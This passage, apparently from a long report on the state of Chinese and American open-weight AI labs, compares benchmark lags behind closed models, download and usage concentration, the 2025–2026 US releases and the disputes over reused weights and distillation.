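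Mowshowitz quotes a more charitable explanation from Teortaxes, a commentator who admires DeepSeek. Teortaxes says the big American companies work hard to make their models good at the jobs customers most often need, coding above all. Another lab's model could therefore be nearly as capable underneath but less useful. On this view, benchmarks measure how close a lab is to having a competitive product, and some of the remaining work is expensive.

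A model can also score well but answer slowly. Artificial Analysis found that K2 Thinking generated 140 million tokens to complete the index, about twice as many as GPT-5 and 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek's V3.2. Moonshot's standard service produced about eight tokens a second. At that speed, an answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than ten minutes. Many users would not wait that long, but the index counts a correct answer however long it takes.

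Artificial Analysis similarly warned that MiniMax-M2, which was strong at following instructions and using tools, might do worse than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models on some general tasks. This fits M2's mediocre Arena score. Whether MiniMax belongs among the leaders therefore depends on whether one wants a coding agent or a chatbot.

### How far behind the frontier

So far the comparison has been with the best American open model. Testing the claim that Chinese developers "match global competition" also requires a comparison with closed models. The usual measure is the number of months since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model.

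Epoch AI first estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the ECI, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its later estimate, which covers the period since January 2026, is four months and 8 points. Both estimates are for the best open model at any given time, regardless of who made it. Epoch's seven-month estimate, which The Decoder cited, compares Chinese models with American ones since 2023.

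The individual scores show how uncertain such averages are. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest ECI score of the Chinese open models available on 4 December 2025.

| Model | Release in 2025 | ECI score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 7 August | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| o3 (closed) | 16 April | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
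| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 25 July | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September | 141.4 | 133.0–147.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |

V3.2 was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which agrees with Epoch's average. But V3.2 scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier, so by that comparison it was further behind than either average suggests. The two models' ranges overlap so much, however, that V3.2 might be better than o3 or considerably worse. GLM-4.6 leads gpt-oss-120b by only 0.6 points, so Z.ai's place among the four labs that pass the ECI test could easily be luck.

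The two indices also rank individual American companies differently against the Chinese labs. On Artificial Analysis's index, K2 Thinking and V3.2 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4 (65) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63). Anyone using that index could reasonably say that two Chinese labs had matched strong American competition in early December. On the ECI, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are slightly ahead of every Chinese open model in the table.

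A second way to estimate the lag is to use separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. Each benchmark has a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to pass a threshold and the release of the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that no open model reached until DeepSeek-R1 was released on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

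This method, applied to 17 benchmarks with about 110 such crossings, gives a lag in mid-2026 of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. From mid-2024 on, the results are nearly the same if only Chinese open models are counted, because few other open models have passed a threshold first.

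The obvious explanation for the difference is that open-model developers tune their models to public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. If so, public leaderboards make Chinese labs look several months closer to the frontier than they are. But two problems with the testing may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in those services sometimes lower the scores. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

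Specialists also disagree about whether the lag is growing. In its year-end report, Artificial Analysis called the gap between open and closed models steady through 2025. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open models three to six points behind the leading closed ones, down from about 13 a year earlier, which suggests that the gap had narrowed. The private benchmarks and DeepSeek's own assessment suggest that it has widened. I would give more weight to the private benchmarks, since training on the test can't explain their results, but the choice matters little for the count because every estimate places the Chinese open models behind the best closed one.

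### Counting downloads

A lab can also count as competitive if people choose its models. Far fewer labs meet this standard, though the available figures measure use only indirectly.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face's complete record of model downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models of all kinds. They counted at most one download per user per day to limit the effect of programs that download the same file repeatedly. They put China's share of downloads in the year to August 2025 at 17.1 percent and America's at 15.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead.

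Meinhardt and colleagues quote the 17.1 percent as a share of all Hugging Face downloads, but it covers only models less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues left out older models because many of their downloads are automatic. For instance, one popular software package downloads a small 2022 model from Meta every time its developers run their tests. The restriction makes sense, but it favors countries with many recent releases. Over the period since 2020, China's share was 6.3 percent.

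DeepSeek accounted for 9.6 of the 17.1 percentage points and Qwen for 4.6. All other Chinese developers, including those that make image and video models, shared the remaining 2.9. Each download counts toward whoever uploaded the file, which understates the original developers' influence because many people get their models from groups that compress them or convert them to other formats. The largest of these groups, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of downloads.

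Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and counted all downloads from November 2023 to March 2026, whatever the model's age. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, and American models had 723 million. Qwen replaces DeepSeek as the Chinese leader partly because it was growing fast and partly because the counting method is different. Lambert and Brand include repeated automatic downloads, which are most common for small models, and Alibaba publishes many small models.

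### Why small models get so many downloads

About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These models run on an ordinary computer, so more people can try them. Programmers also use them to check that their software works, and an automated test may download the same model many times a day. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

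For large models, by contrast, download counts understate use. A company can download Kimi K2 once to its own servers and serve a million customers from that copy, but Hugging Face records only one download.

Small models add heavily to download totals. By May 2026 Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, had 108 million downloads, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had about 33 million downloads, as many as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. But among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads.

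To correct for size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. A result above 1 means the model is on course for its size category's top ten. The strong Chinese releases of late 2025 did not do especially well on this measure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 stayed below 1 throughout, K2 Thinking hovered around it, and MiniMax's M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months. Most of these models beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the leaderboards, but gpt-oss-120b was at 20 after six months, so good leaderboard scores evidently did not guarantee downloads.

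### The effective number of developers

Economists often describe concentration with the sum of squared market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Dividing one by this sum gives the effective number of competitors:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With twelve labs, N is 12 if they have equal market shares, but only 1.2 if one has 90 percent of the market and the other eleven divide the rest equally.

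Qwen has 942 / 1,150, or 82 percent, of the Chinese downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and the square of that share is 0.671. If one company had the remaining 18 percent, the sum of squares would be 0.704 and N would be 1.42. If the remainder were spread over a very large number of labs, their squares would add almost nothing and N would be 1.49. The effective number is therefore below 1.5 however the remainder is divided. With the 128 million downloads that DeepSeek had reached by January 2026, it is about 1.46.

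Derivative models are even more concentrated. In February 2026, 70 percent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked came from Chinese models, and 69 percent came from Qwen alone. That puts N at about 1.03, so people who adapt models had practically one Chinese supplier. This concentration had started by 2025. The Stanford brief reproduces CAISI's finding that Hugging Face by then had more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined.

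The figures from Longpre and colleagues give a higher number, because DeepSeek's and Qwen's shares were closer and automatic downloads counted for less. DeepSeek had 56 percent of the Chinese total and Qwen had 27 percent, so N is at most 2.6.

### Tokens and scientific papers

OpenRouter counts the tokens that each model processes for its users. Token counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do, and they don't understate the use of large models. DeepSeek had 75.6 percent of open-model tokens in June 2025. By January 2026 its share had fallen to 31.1 percent, and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent, almost all of it from a model released in mid-December. Chinese labs together had 72.7 percent that month. N among Chinese labs rose from at most 1.75 in June to about 3 in January.

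These shares cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they miss labs whose use is spread over many models, as Alibaba's is. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures favor models that people can't easily get elsewhere. New models are also often free for their first few weeks, which may explain some of Xiaomi's sudden success. Lambert and Brand are less worried and find that the different measures of use show broadly the same trends.

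Automated downloads and free trials can't do much to distort counts of model use in scientific papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and identified about 157,000 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. Among such papers from the first half of 2026, 22.0 percent used Qwen, 3.0 percent DeepSeek and 0.1 percent Kimi. Qwen's share of the Chinese total is again 82 percent, and N is 1.4, almost exactly the figure for downloads. Automated traffic therefore can't be the main reason for Qwen's lead.

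The preference for Chinese models is strongest in China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with at least one author affiliated with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent.

| Measure of use | Period | Largest Chinese lab and its share of the Chinese total | Effective number |
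|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Alibaba, 99% | 1.0 |
| Papers using one model family | January–June 2026 | Alibaba, 82% | 1.4 |
| Downloads of language models | November 2023–March 2026 | Alibaba, 82% | 1.4–1.5 |
| Downloads of the ten most popular models above 250 billion parameters | To May 2026 | DeepSeek, 75% | 1.7 |
| Downloads of models under a year old | August 2024–August 2025 | DeepSeek, 56% | At most 2.6 |
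| OpenRouter tokens, top ten models | January 2026 | DeepSeek, 43% | 2.8–3.1 |

Other labs' models can be good even when the effective number is low. Kimi K2 Thinking led the open models on the Intelligence Index but had a tiny share of downloads. The number is a better guide to how much would change if one company stopped publishing, which depends on how easily its users could switch. OpenRouter users can switch by changing a line of code, and Meta's share of the tokens there fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. People who have adapted a model or built their research on it switch more slowly, and Meta's aging Llama models still supplied 11 percent of new derivatives in February 2026.

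## How the US field compares

Lambert and Brand put the Chinese field at roughly 20 labs. Their November 2025 list of active American open-model builders has 13: Ai2, Arcee, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Liquid AI, Microsoft, Moondream, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, ServiceNow and Stanford University. Reflection, a heavily funded startup, had not yet released a model. The other twelve had all pretrained their own models, though some were very specialized. Moondream makes vision models, for example, and Hugging Face's language models are tiny.

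Lambert and Brand were unsure about three more companies. Meta had gone silent after Llama 4, and Reka had not updated its models for some time. xAI had often promised to release old versions of Grok but had published nothing that other developers found useful.

The United States had 12 open-model developers, many fewer than China's 20, but it clearly had no shortage of them. The two countries differed more in what their developers released than in how many they had.

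### The main American releases of 2025

| Developer | Model | Parameters | License | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 117 billion (5 billion active), 21 billion (4 billion active) | Apache 2.0 | Reasoning and tool use |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 9 billion | Nvidia's own | Fast reasoning on modest hardware |
| Google | Gemma 3 | Up to 27 billion | Google's own | Many languages, images |
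| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | 7 billion, 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Research |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 reasoning models | About 4 billion to 14 billion | MIT | Reasoning on small devices |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 | Up to 32 billion (9 billion active) | Apache 2.0 | Business software |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 109 billion, 400 billion (17 billion active in each) | Meta's own | General use, images |

Williams considers gpt-oss-120b "almost certainly the most capable American open model" of the year. OpenAI said the gpt-oss models came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and going from low to high raises gpt-oss-120b's Intelligence Index score from 48 to 61. But the model has little factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it got 16.8 percent right, against 70 percent for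 Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, and when it couldn't answer a question, it almost always made up an answer. Brand and Lambert also found it weak in languages other than English.

Gemma 3 has nearly the opposite profile. Brand and Lambert praise its command of many languages and its ability to process images, which few other Western open models could do well. Nvidia and IBM concentrated on speed, replacing much of the usual attention with Mamba layers, which condense earlier text into a running summary. MiniMax's M1 took a similar approach.

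Llama 4 was the only American release of the year on the scale of the Chinese flagships. Its Maverick model has more parameters than GLM-4.5, but Lambert and Brand call the release a "fiasco", and Meta did not release a successor that year.

### One yardstick for both countries

Brand and Lambert's December tiers cover both countries, so they allow a fairer comparison than two separate lists. The table below gives a running total of labs for each country, starting from the top tier. Skywork has ties to both Singapore and China. The table counts it as Chinese, as Lambert and Brand do in *The ATOM Report*, and counts Hugging Face as American, as the November list does.

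| Tiers included | Chinese labs | US labs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier and close competitors | 5 | 0 |
| Also noteworthy | 9 | 3 |
| Also specialists | 11 | 10 |
| Also on the rise | 17 | 12 |
| Also honorable mentions | 20 | 13 |

The three American labs in the "noteworthy" tier are IBM, Nvidia and Google. Seven more, including OpenAI, Ai2 and Microsoft, are in the specialist tier, which contains labs that had trained few models or had concentrated on a niche, such as models small enough for a phone. The two countries look similar only when the specialists are counted. Meta is in the bottom tier.

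OpenAI may be ranked too low, since gpt-oss-120b scored higher on the Intelligence Index than the best open models of several Chinese labs ranked above OpenAI. But the tiers reflect a lab's contributions over the whole year, and OpenAI's were mostly two models released on the same day. Moving OpenAI up to the close competitors would change the first row to five against one.

China also leads when only larger models are counted. Fourteen Chinese developers pretrained a general-purpose language model of at least 30 billion parameters and released it openly in 2025, if Huawei's account of its models is true. Six American developers did the same: OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Ai2 and Stanford, whose Marin project published a 32-billion-parameter model. Nvidia qualifies through Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from December. xAI makes seven if Grok 2 is counted, an older model whose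 weights it published that August. Google falls just short, with a 27-billion-parameter model.

### Why American labs built small

The large American companies have more computing power than the Chinese developers and could have trained a model like Kimi K2. But OpenAI and Google sell access to their closed models, and a free model of the same quality would compete with those models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss, which it compared to one of its smaller models, two days before the closed GPT-5.

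Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that demand for open models is plentiful and that economics alone determines supply. A Chinese startup may have to publish its best model before foreign customers will try it, while an American company that already has those customers gains much less from publishing. Nvidia sells chips, so it probably benefits whenever people run more models, whoever made them. This may explain why it kept releasing models while others hesitated.

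Some models were also small by design. Brand and Lambert say that researchers can adapt Olmo 3's modestly sized, dense models more easily than large MoE models. They thought other developers were neglecting this use after Llama declined and Alibaba decided to withhold some of its base models. Ai2, the nonprofit that developed Olmo 3, also had much less money than the big companies, though the National Science Foundation and Nvidia had recently granted it $150 million to build open models for scientists.

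Meta's retreat probably mattered most. Meta had both the money to train very large models and a history of giving its best ones away. According to *The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, 44 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2024 came from Meta's models, but Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By then Llama 4 had failed to win developers back. In December, Lambert and Brand mentioned many reports that Meta's next models would be closed. No other American company had taken over Meta's role.

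### Open data and early checkpoints

American labs led in openness about how they made their models. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data and code, and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can use these to study how a skill develops or which data it came from, whereas with most Chinese models they can examine only the finished model.

Checkpoints can also be useful to companies. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of Olmo's leaders, told Williams that many people have tried fine-tuning only on the final version of a model and so think it doesn't work. For example, when a developer uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding, this can weaken its other skills. A company that wants the model to give feedback on writing may then do better to fine-tune an earlier checkpoint.

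Stanford's Marin and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are open in the same way, and Nvidia publishes most of the training data for Nemotron. None of the examples of fully open models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) comes from a Chinese company. But fully open models did not get top scores. Williams lists the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 36 points on the Intelligence Index and a Qwen3 model of the same size at 52. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The American advantage in openness is therefore mostly in models that few people would choose for their performance.

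### Adoption adjusted for size

The strongest evidence for American open models comes from the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) in *The ATOM Report*. RAM divides a model's downloads by the tenth-highest total among models of similar size and the same age. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth-highest total instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average far above a typical model's downloads.

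| Model | Country | Size category (parameters) | RAM, 7 days | RAM, 30 days | RAM, 60 days | Downloads in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 6.5 million |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 billion | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 3.2 million |
| GLM-5 | China | Above 250 billion | 5.9 | 20.2 | 9.1 | 6.6 million |
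| Kimi K2.5 | China | Above 250 billion | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | Above 250 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 million |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model released in 2026, is the fairest comparison with Qwen3.5-122B, which is almost the same size and came out in February of that year. Nvidia's model had about 60 percent more downloads after 60 days, even though Qwen's developer dominates open models overall.

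The best American models outscored the best Chinese ones partly because they were in an easier size category. Dividing a model's downloads by its RAM score gives the tenth-place total for its category. At 60 days, that total was about 475,000 for models with 100 billion to 250 billion parameters and about 730,000 for larger ones. Against the higher total, gpt-oss-120b would score about 9 and Nemotron 3 Super about 7. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well, although they are much harder to run. The two American models were still successful, though they faced little competition from the strongest Chinese labs in their size range.

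In May 2026, American models led total downloads in four of Lambert and Brand's seven size categories. The leaders were the two gpt-oss models and two Llama models from 2024. The newer American developers that Lambert and Brand tracked, including Nvidia and Ai2, had about 56 million downloads in total from August 2025 to late March 2026, compared with 153.6 million for Qwen in February alone.

American models may be popular more because of where they come from than because of their quality. Williams spoke to several people whose organizations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. An American model that is nearly as good has little competition for these customers. Lambert observed in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026) that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

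### The American releases of 2026

Google and Nvidia continued to improve their model families in 2026. Gemma 3's license had let Google restrict use remotely, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Interconnects called Gemma 4 "a wild success". Nvidia added the larger Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. Arcee released new models early in the year, and Poolside, a startup missing from the 2025 list, released three or four within a few months.

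Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was the first newcomer to release a model close in size to Kimi K2. Its *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, that the company trained from scratch and released in July. Two weeks later, the company released a version with 276 billion parameters, which performed about as well as the original according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Thinking Machines also sells Tinker, a service for customizing models, so it has a commercial reason to publish weights that people can adapt.

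In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand thought Inkling's scores were decent but not at the frontier. Their top five labs in July 2026 were the same Chinese labs as in December 2025, in a different order. Lambert guessed that an American company would join them by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection.

Open-model releases sped up in the fall. On 7 October, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that several Western companies had released open models within a week. Reflection finally entered the field with Beam, which *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026) presented as a new American contender for the best open model. But Reflection announced Beam's scores before publishing its weights, and Meta released a better model in the meantime.

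Between mid-October and the start of December, three models in turn took the position of best American open model.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 816 billion | 42 billion | Meta's own |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 (planned) |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Amazon's own |

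Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as a tool for coding and long agent tasks. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Lambert placed it above Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had come out over the summer. Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam together had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

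Meta's license requires products that use the model to display "Built with Muse", and companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to offer it in their products. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the conditions. Chinese licenses are no longer all looser than Meta's, since Kimi K3's has a similar revenue threshold. Meta kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed.

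Inkling 2 Small is more than twice the size of Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, 18 more than its predecessor, but it used about four times as many tokens per task. That score would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China, ahead of Muse Spark Open, once its weights were available. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines promised to release them the following week, after outside safety tests. It had presumably done so by 1 December, when Amazon included the model in a comparison of open-weight models.

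OpenAI does not seem to have released another major open model since gpt-oss. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open releases lists nothing newer from the company, and Amazon's comparison has no OpenAI model in the open category.

### Amazon's Ergo and the open frontier

No American open-weight model had matched the best Chinese one by early December 2026, but Amazon's Ergo had come close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, and Ergo led the American open models with 323. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's score 177 days earlier, which puts Ergo about three months behind Kimi.

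Raschka's figures also show that Ergo scores higher on this index than an older Chinese flagship, Kimi K3, which was one of the two leading open models in July. A closed model had reached Kimi K3's score in the spring, 95 days before K3's weights came out in the summer, but no closed model reached Ergo's score until June. Ergo scores lower than the version Moonshot released in the fall.

Amazon (2026) published a more detailed comparison. The table shows three of the tests: DeepSWE for software engineering, Terminal-Bench 4.0 for tasks in a computer terminal, and AutomationBench-AA for office work.

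| Open model | Country | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | US | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | US | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Amazon ran the first two tests itself, but the scores in the last column come from an independent leaderboard, where the top three are in the same order. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on eight of the nine public tests in the comparison. Ergo was the best on the other, FrontierSWE v2, where it scored 31.5 to GLM-5.3's 30.2. Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on eight of the nine. The comparison has no models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax, so it doesn't show that Ergo ranks second among open models.

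Ergo also came first among open models on three private Amazon tests. Amazon says it kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data. But it drew them from its own businesses and probably designed Ergo with similar work in mind, so the public tests are better evidence.

Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) cites a report that Amazon optimized the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. Amazon also wrote its own license for Ergo instead of using a standard one. On scores alone, there is a good case for including Amazon in Brand and Lambert's group of close competitors. But Ergo is the first open-weight model Amazon developed in-house, while the Chinese labs in that group had each released several strong ones.

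## Whether these are independent efforts

Fourteen Chinese developers, including Huawei if its own account is true, pretrained and openly released a large language model in 2025. But the labs borrow from each other and from American companies, some share investors, and all of them need chips that are hard to get in China. Borrowing weights makes a lab more dependent than borrowing methods, because a lab that starts from Alibaba's weights can't build its next model the same way if Alibaba stops publishing, but it can keep using a published training method it has learned.

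### Building on another lab's weights

According to Interconnects, Skywork's reasoning model OR1 starts from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers, and its vision model R1V3 starts from InternVL3, which uses Qwen2.5 as its language model. Alibaba did the original language pretraining for both, so Skywork does not add to the number of Chinese labs that can build a base model.

Reusing another lab's model doesn't always mean that a lab lacks the skill to do without it. Early versions of InternVL mostly used InternLM, a language model from the same circle of researchers in Shanghai, before the developers switched to Qwen. ByteDance pretrained Seed-OSS itself but also made a small video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's models. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, that this captioning model was the most downloaded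 on Hugging Face in late 2025. The count should depend on whether a lab's main language model is built on someone else's, so it would make little sense to drop ByteDance over the captioning model. Luong's table lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which would disqualify DeepSeek, but only the small distilled versions are built on them.

Huawei's case is less clear. On 4 July 2025, four days after the company released Pangu Pro MoE, someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The Pangu model has about five times as many parameters, but a developer can "upcycle" a dense model by copying parts of it into the experts of a larger MoE model and then training the result further. The two main pieces of evidence were that the models' attention parameters had similar distributions, with a correlation of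 0.927, and that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that it had not trained the model from another manufacturer's (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and that it had followed the rules when referencing other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

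That would explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights. The correlation is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how often independently trained models are that similar on the same measure. It also comes from a single anonymous author, whose analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder. Nor is it evidence about the origin of Huawei's much larger Pangu Ultra MoE. Huawei's place in the count is therefore uncertain. The other thirteen developers say they pretrained their main models themselves, so reused weights would remove at most one developer from the count.

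### The distillation accusations

A lab that pretrains its own model can still get some of the model's skill from an American one by training on the American model's answers. Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a specific lab with high confidence.

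In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 had become public on 1 July, and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replying sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". The timing is a good argument against Fable 5 having contributed much to K3, but Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models.

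China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval and said the accusations lacked any evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, notes that the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

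Several US agencies made more detailed accusations in September. They said that DeepSeek had been running an organized campaign since late 2024 to generate training data for R1, and that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable 5 (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese ministry called this groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had thought it was too early to tell.

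Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in their accusations because they sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, saying that people wrongly take the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that the controls have failed. The courts may never test the claims. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Even skeptics such as Lambert and Brand have no doubt that Chinese labs train on some output from American models, but they disagree with the accusers about how much it helps.

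### How much distillation helps

Anthropic's figures for the three labs differ greatly. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the following amounts.

| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
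| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, tool use |

Interconnects considers DeepSeek's total negligible and the other two substantial. For comparison, Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. But Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and 85 billion tokens is about half a percent of that. Exchanges on this scale could noticeably improve a model's post-training but could not replace pretraining, so a lab that distills still needs most of the skills and equipment of one that doesn't. The figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models, so the true totals could be higher.

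Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the advantage from distillation is large and growing, though he says in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that it would be a mistake to credit distillation with all of the Chinese labs' success. Reinforcement learning has become crucial to performance, and it needs practice environments that are expensive to build. A Chinese lab can skip much of that work by using a frontier model as the teacher. Thompson also quotes two investors, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a near-frontier one. On that view, distillation could account for a small share of a Chinese model's ability but a large share of its lead over American open models.

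*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, by Lambert, draws the opposite conclusion from the growth of reinforcement learning. Lambert says that distillation mainly helps before this stage, when a lab fine-tunes its model on perhaps a million worked examples. These examples can give the model a start in an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, but it still needs a great deal of work to perform like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. During reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. As labs spend more on this stage, the early examples account for less of the final result.

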